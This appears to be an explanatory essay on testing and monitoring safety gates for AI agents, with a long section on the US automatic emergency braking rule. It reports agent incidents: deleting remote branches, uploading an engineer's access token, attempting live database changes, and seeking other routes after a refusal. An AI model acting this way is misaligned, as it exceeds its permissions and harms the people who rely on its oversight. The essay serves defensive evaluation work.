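The cheapest test is replay, which means running the gate on recorded cases with known outcomes. Anthropic's internal incident log could supply some of these cases, including an agent that deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted changes to a live database. Replay is easy to repeat after every update. Bhardwaj argues that four of six kinds of agent test can run on recordings alone, without paying for new runs.

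Records contain only the harm that somebody noticed, as with Anthropic's 52 overeager actions. Suppose employees notice half of such actions, and the gate misses 17% of the noticed ones but 50% of the subtler ones that employees overlook. The gate's true miss rate would be about a third, twice the measured 17%. A recording also cannot show what an agent would have done after a refusal, such as trying another way to get the same result.

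The next step is shadow mode, in which the gate runs alongside the live system without blocking any actions. This tests the gate on current work and shows how long its checks take under a real load. The designer can also see what happens after the actions it would have blocked. The old safeguards have to stay in place during this stage because the new gate is not yet protecting anybody.

Finding the misses in a silent run is hard. In the example of 100,000 actions, a reviewer could check all 483 blocks in a few days, but the 17 misses are hidden among 99,517 passes. A random sample of 1,000 passes would contain 0.17 misses on average, so it would probably contain none. A better method is to sample heavily from actions the gate nearly blocked and lightly from those it rated plainly safe, then weight the results to match the original proportions. Even this will not find actions the gate wrongly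 rated plainly safe unless the light sample is large.

Because dangerous actions are rare, a designer can test a gate by adding imitations of them to the live stream, with software that discards each one whatever the verdict. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test after they have answered. At one planted action per 500 real ones, 100,000 real actions would be accompanied by 200 cases with known answers, twice the number of real dangerous actions. Anthropic's test of human approval also used planted commands.

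A fair set of planted cases includes urgent, legitimate actions as well as dangerous ones, because otherwise a gate could score perfectly by blocking everything unusual. AgentAbstain paired sound tasks with flawed ones for the same reason. The main weakness of planting cases is that somebody has to think of them. People and models may also learn to recognise them, for example because the planted commands all use the same invented server name. Each planted case also takes some of the attention of any human reviewers.

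After that, a limited release lets the gate block real actions for a few users, or only actions that are easy to redo. The designer sees for the first time whether people wait, argue with the gate or turn it off. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) notes that companies already decide whether to continue a software release using tests that remain valid under continuous monitoring. But a release covering 1,000 actions would contain only about one dangerous action, so it measures inconvenience far better than safety. Volunteers may be more patient than other users. Attackers may also ignore a gate that protects 1% of their targets, then study it closely once it protects all of them.

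A randomised comparison is the best way to find out whether a gate reduces harm overall. The designer randomly assigns people or teams to different gates and compares the total harm in each group, as in the MADIT-RIT trial of defibrillator settings. Randomising individual actions would work less well, because someone whose first action is blocked may do the next one differently.

A randomized trial of a gate has to be large when harm is rare. If serious harm occurs in one session in 1,000 and the gate halves that rate, the trial needs about 47,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No trial is large enough for the rarest disasters, and nobody should remove a hospital's or a missile force's safeguards at random to measure their effect. A trial lasting a few weeks can also miss effects that develop slowly, such as reviewers losing interest.

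### What would have happened to a blocked action

When a gate blocks an action, nobody sees what the action would have done. If the gate blocks the deletion of a folder, the folder's survival doesn't show whether anybody needed it. A gate's records therefore can't show how many of its blocks were wrongful. Complaints give a partial answer, but they come mostly from people who were sure they were right and had time to write. With a defibrillator, the hidden outcome is what would have happened without the shock, because nobody can tell afterward whether the rhythm would have stopped by itself.

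Cho and colleagues study a related problem, in which nobody directly observes whether an agent's decisions were correct. One of their examples is an agent that changes a website to get people to use it more. Experiments on visitors give noisy evidence for and against each change. The researchers convert this evidence into e-values, which they use to calculate upper and lower bounds on the share of good decisions. The bounds hold even if the decisions depend on each other or somebody stops the agent early.

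The method still needs some measurement of what each decision did. Without one, the bounds have to allow for the decision being either right or wrong. If a gate blocks 483 actions and no one learns anything more about them, the share of wrongful blocks could be anywhere from none to all.

The designer can get some evidence of whether the gate's blocks are right by choosing a few blocked actions at random and running them in an isolated copy, as Caper does with commands. Suppose the gate runs one in 20 blocked actions this way, 24 in total, and four turn out to be dangerous. That suggests about 17% of the blocks were right, with a range from 7% to 36%. For emails or payments, which nobody can test in isolation, an expert who doesn't know the gate's verdict can judge a random sample instead. The expert will sometimes be wrong, but not always in the same cases as the gate.

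### The American rule for automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not braked enough. Braking when no collision is imminent is a wrongful action, because a car behind may hit the one that stopped, and failing to brake in time is a wrongful hold. A 2024 federal rule includes tests of new cars for both errors.

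eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out the tests. The car has to stop or slow without touching:

- a stopped car ahead, from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h, or up to 100 km/h if a robot also presses the brake pedal
- a car ahead that is moving slowly or braking
- an adult dummy that is standing in the road, crossing it or walking along it, in some tests after dark
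- a child dummy that emerges from behind parked cars, from any speed up to 50 km/h

Two tests measure false braking. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars. The car passes if the automatic system adds less than 0.25 g to the braking a driver would produce, which means slowing the car by less than about 9 km/h more each second.

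#### Whether one failure should count

Carmakers asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which wrote the rule, to allow some failed runs, such as by passing a car that avoided contact in five runs out of seven. The agency refused. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) explains that an older braking standard allows several attempts because human test drivers vary in how well they brake, whereas in the new tests the car or a robot does the braking. The agency added that more runs on the same track would not resolve some of the carmakers' other concerns, such as differences between test tracks.

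A car that hits the target in one run out of ten would pass a test requiring five contact-free runs out of seven 97% of the time, but would pass a test requiring seven out of seven only 48% of the time. Even a strict test cannot prove that failures are very rare, because fifty runs without contact are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. The strict rule works mainly by giving manufacturers a reason to build in a margin, since the agency can run as many tests as it likes and a single failure counts.

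#### The untested side of the rule

The rule requires much more thorough testing for wrongful holds than for wrongful actions. Cars have to avoid collisions across wide ranges of speed and distance, but both tests for false braking use one speed, in daylight. Running each of these two tests once with the driver braking and once without covers less than half a kilometre of approach in total. Showing that a car brakes falsely less than once in 100,000 km would take about 300,000 km of driving with no false braking.

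The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, objected that cars sensitive enough to pass the tests would brake more often when there was nothing to avoid, and that NHTSA should have estimated this risk. The Alliance's simulations indicated that in one test with a hidden pedestrian, the car has to react within 0.35 seconds, faster than a human driver behind it could.

NHTSA replied that the carmakers had no data showing that false braking would increase. It acknowledged that its two tests were not comprehensive but thought they covered the most common situations. It leaves other cases to investigations and recalls, which can consider the circumstances of each fault. Several manufacturers have already recalled cars for false braking.

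The agency could quantify only one of the two errors. It estimated that allowing cars to touch pedestrians at up to 10 km/h would cause 2,192 more minor injuries a year, 31 moderate ones, 3 serious ones and one death. It assumed that the rate of false braking would stay the same as in existing cars. The rule's estimated benefits are 17 to 21 times its costs, so false braking would have to increase a great deal to outweigh the benefits. The agency's decision is therefore reasonable, but a recall comes only after a problem has occurred on public roads.

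#### Where the rule stands in 2026

Most manufacturers must meet NHTSA's automatic emergency braking mandate by 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed to move the deadline to 1 September 2031. According to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models had difficulty in early tests avoiding contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking, which was missing in 2024. The 2029 deadline remains in force until the agency adopts the change.

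*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the Alliance sued over the rule in January 2025 and that the court put the case on hold the next month. It cites the agency's original estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, which gives some idea of the harm a delay could do. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the extension "an unnecessary delay".

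Drivers will still have automatic braking in the meantime. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported in December that 20 manufacturers had kept a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The extension would postpone the stricter performance tests. It would be easier to defend if the agency used the two years to measure false braking on the road, for example by having manufacturers report how often their cars brake hard when nothing is in the way.

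### Signs that a gate is getting worse

A gate that passed its tests can become less effective without any change to its code. Bypasses, such as sessions with the checks off, permanent exceptions and uses of the fast path, are often the easiest sign to count. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with no checks. If a quarter of an organisation's dangerous actions happen in such sessions, a gate that catches 83% of the rest catches only 62% of the total, a loss that tests of the gate alone would not reveal.

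Reflex approvals are harder to detect, because a high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Reading time gives some indication. If a request takes 20 seconds to read and a growing share of approvals arrive within three seconds, reviewers have stopped reading. Planted cases measure attention more directly. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted dangerous requests in January and 15 of 50 in June, their attention has fallen, whatever their approval rate.

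An automatic check that used to take two seconds and now takes a tenth of a second may have lost its connection to the records it consults and be returning "no problem found" for everything. Monitoring should therefore raise an alarm for unusually short delays as well as long ones.

If a gate starts blocking fewer actions, the agent may have improved, or the gate may have stopped detecting the danger. If the gate still catches planted cases as often as before, the agent has probably improved, or the work has become safer. If it catches them less often, the gate is the more likely cause.

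Changes in what the gate receives can suddenly invalidate old test results. Bhardwaj describes an agent that sends customers' requests to the right department 93% of the time on Monday. The model's supplier then updates it without notice, and by Wednesday the agent is right only 71% of the time. Nobody finds out until customers complain. A CUSUM monitor designed for a fall of that size, with a guaranteed average of 1,000 requests between false alarms, would detect it after about 31 requests. But it would need data on whether each request had reached the right department, which may take days to arrive.

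Bhardwaj proposes monitoring how the agent works as well as whether it succeeds. The software condenses each run into a short profile of features, such as the tools the agent used and the steps it took, then tests whether recent profiles differ from earlier ones. In the experiments, this detected 86% of the changes in behaviour, while tests that recorded only success or failure detected none. A changed profile means that the gate is now checking an agent that behaves differently, though not necessarily more dangerously, so the designer should rerun the recorded and planted cases before relying on the old error rates.
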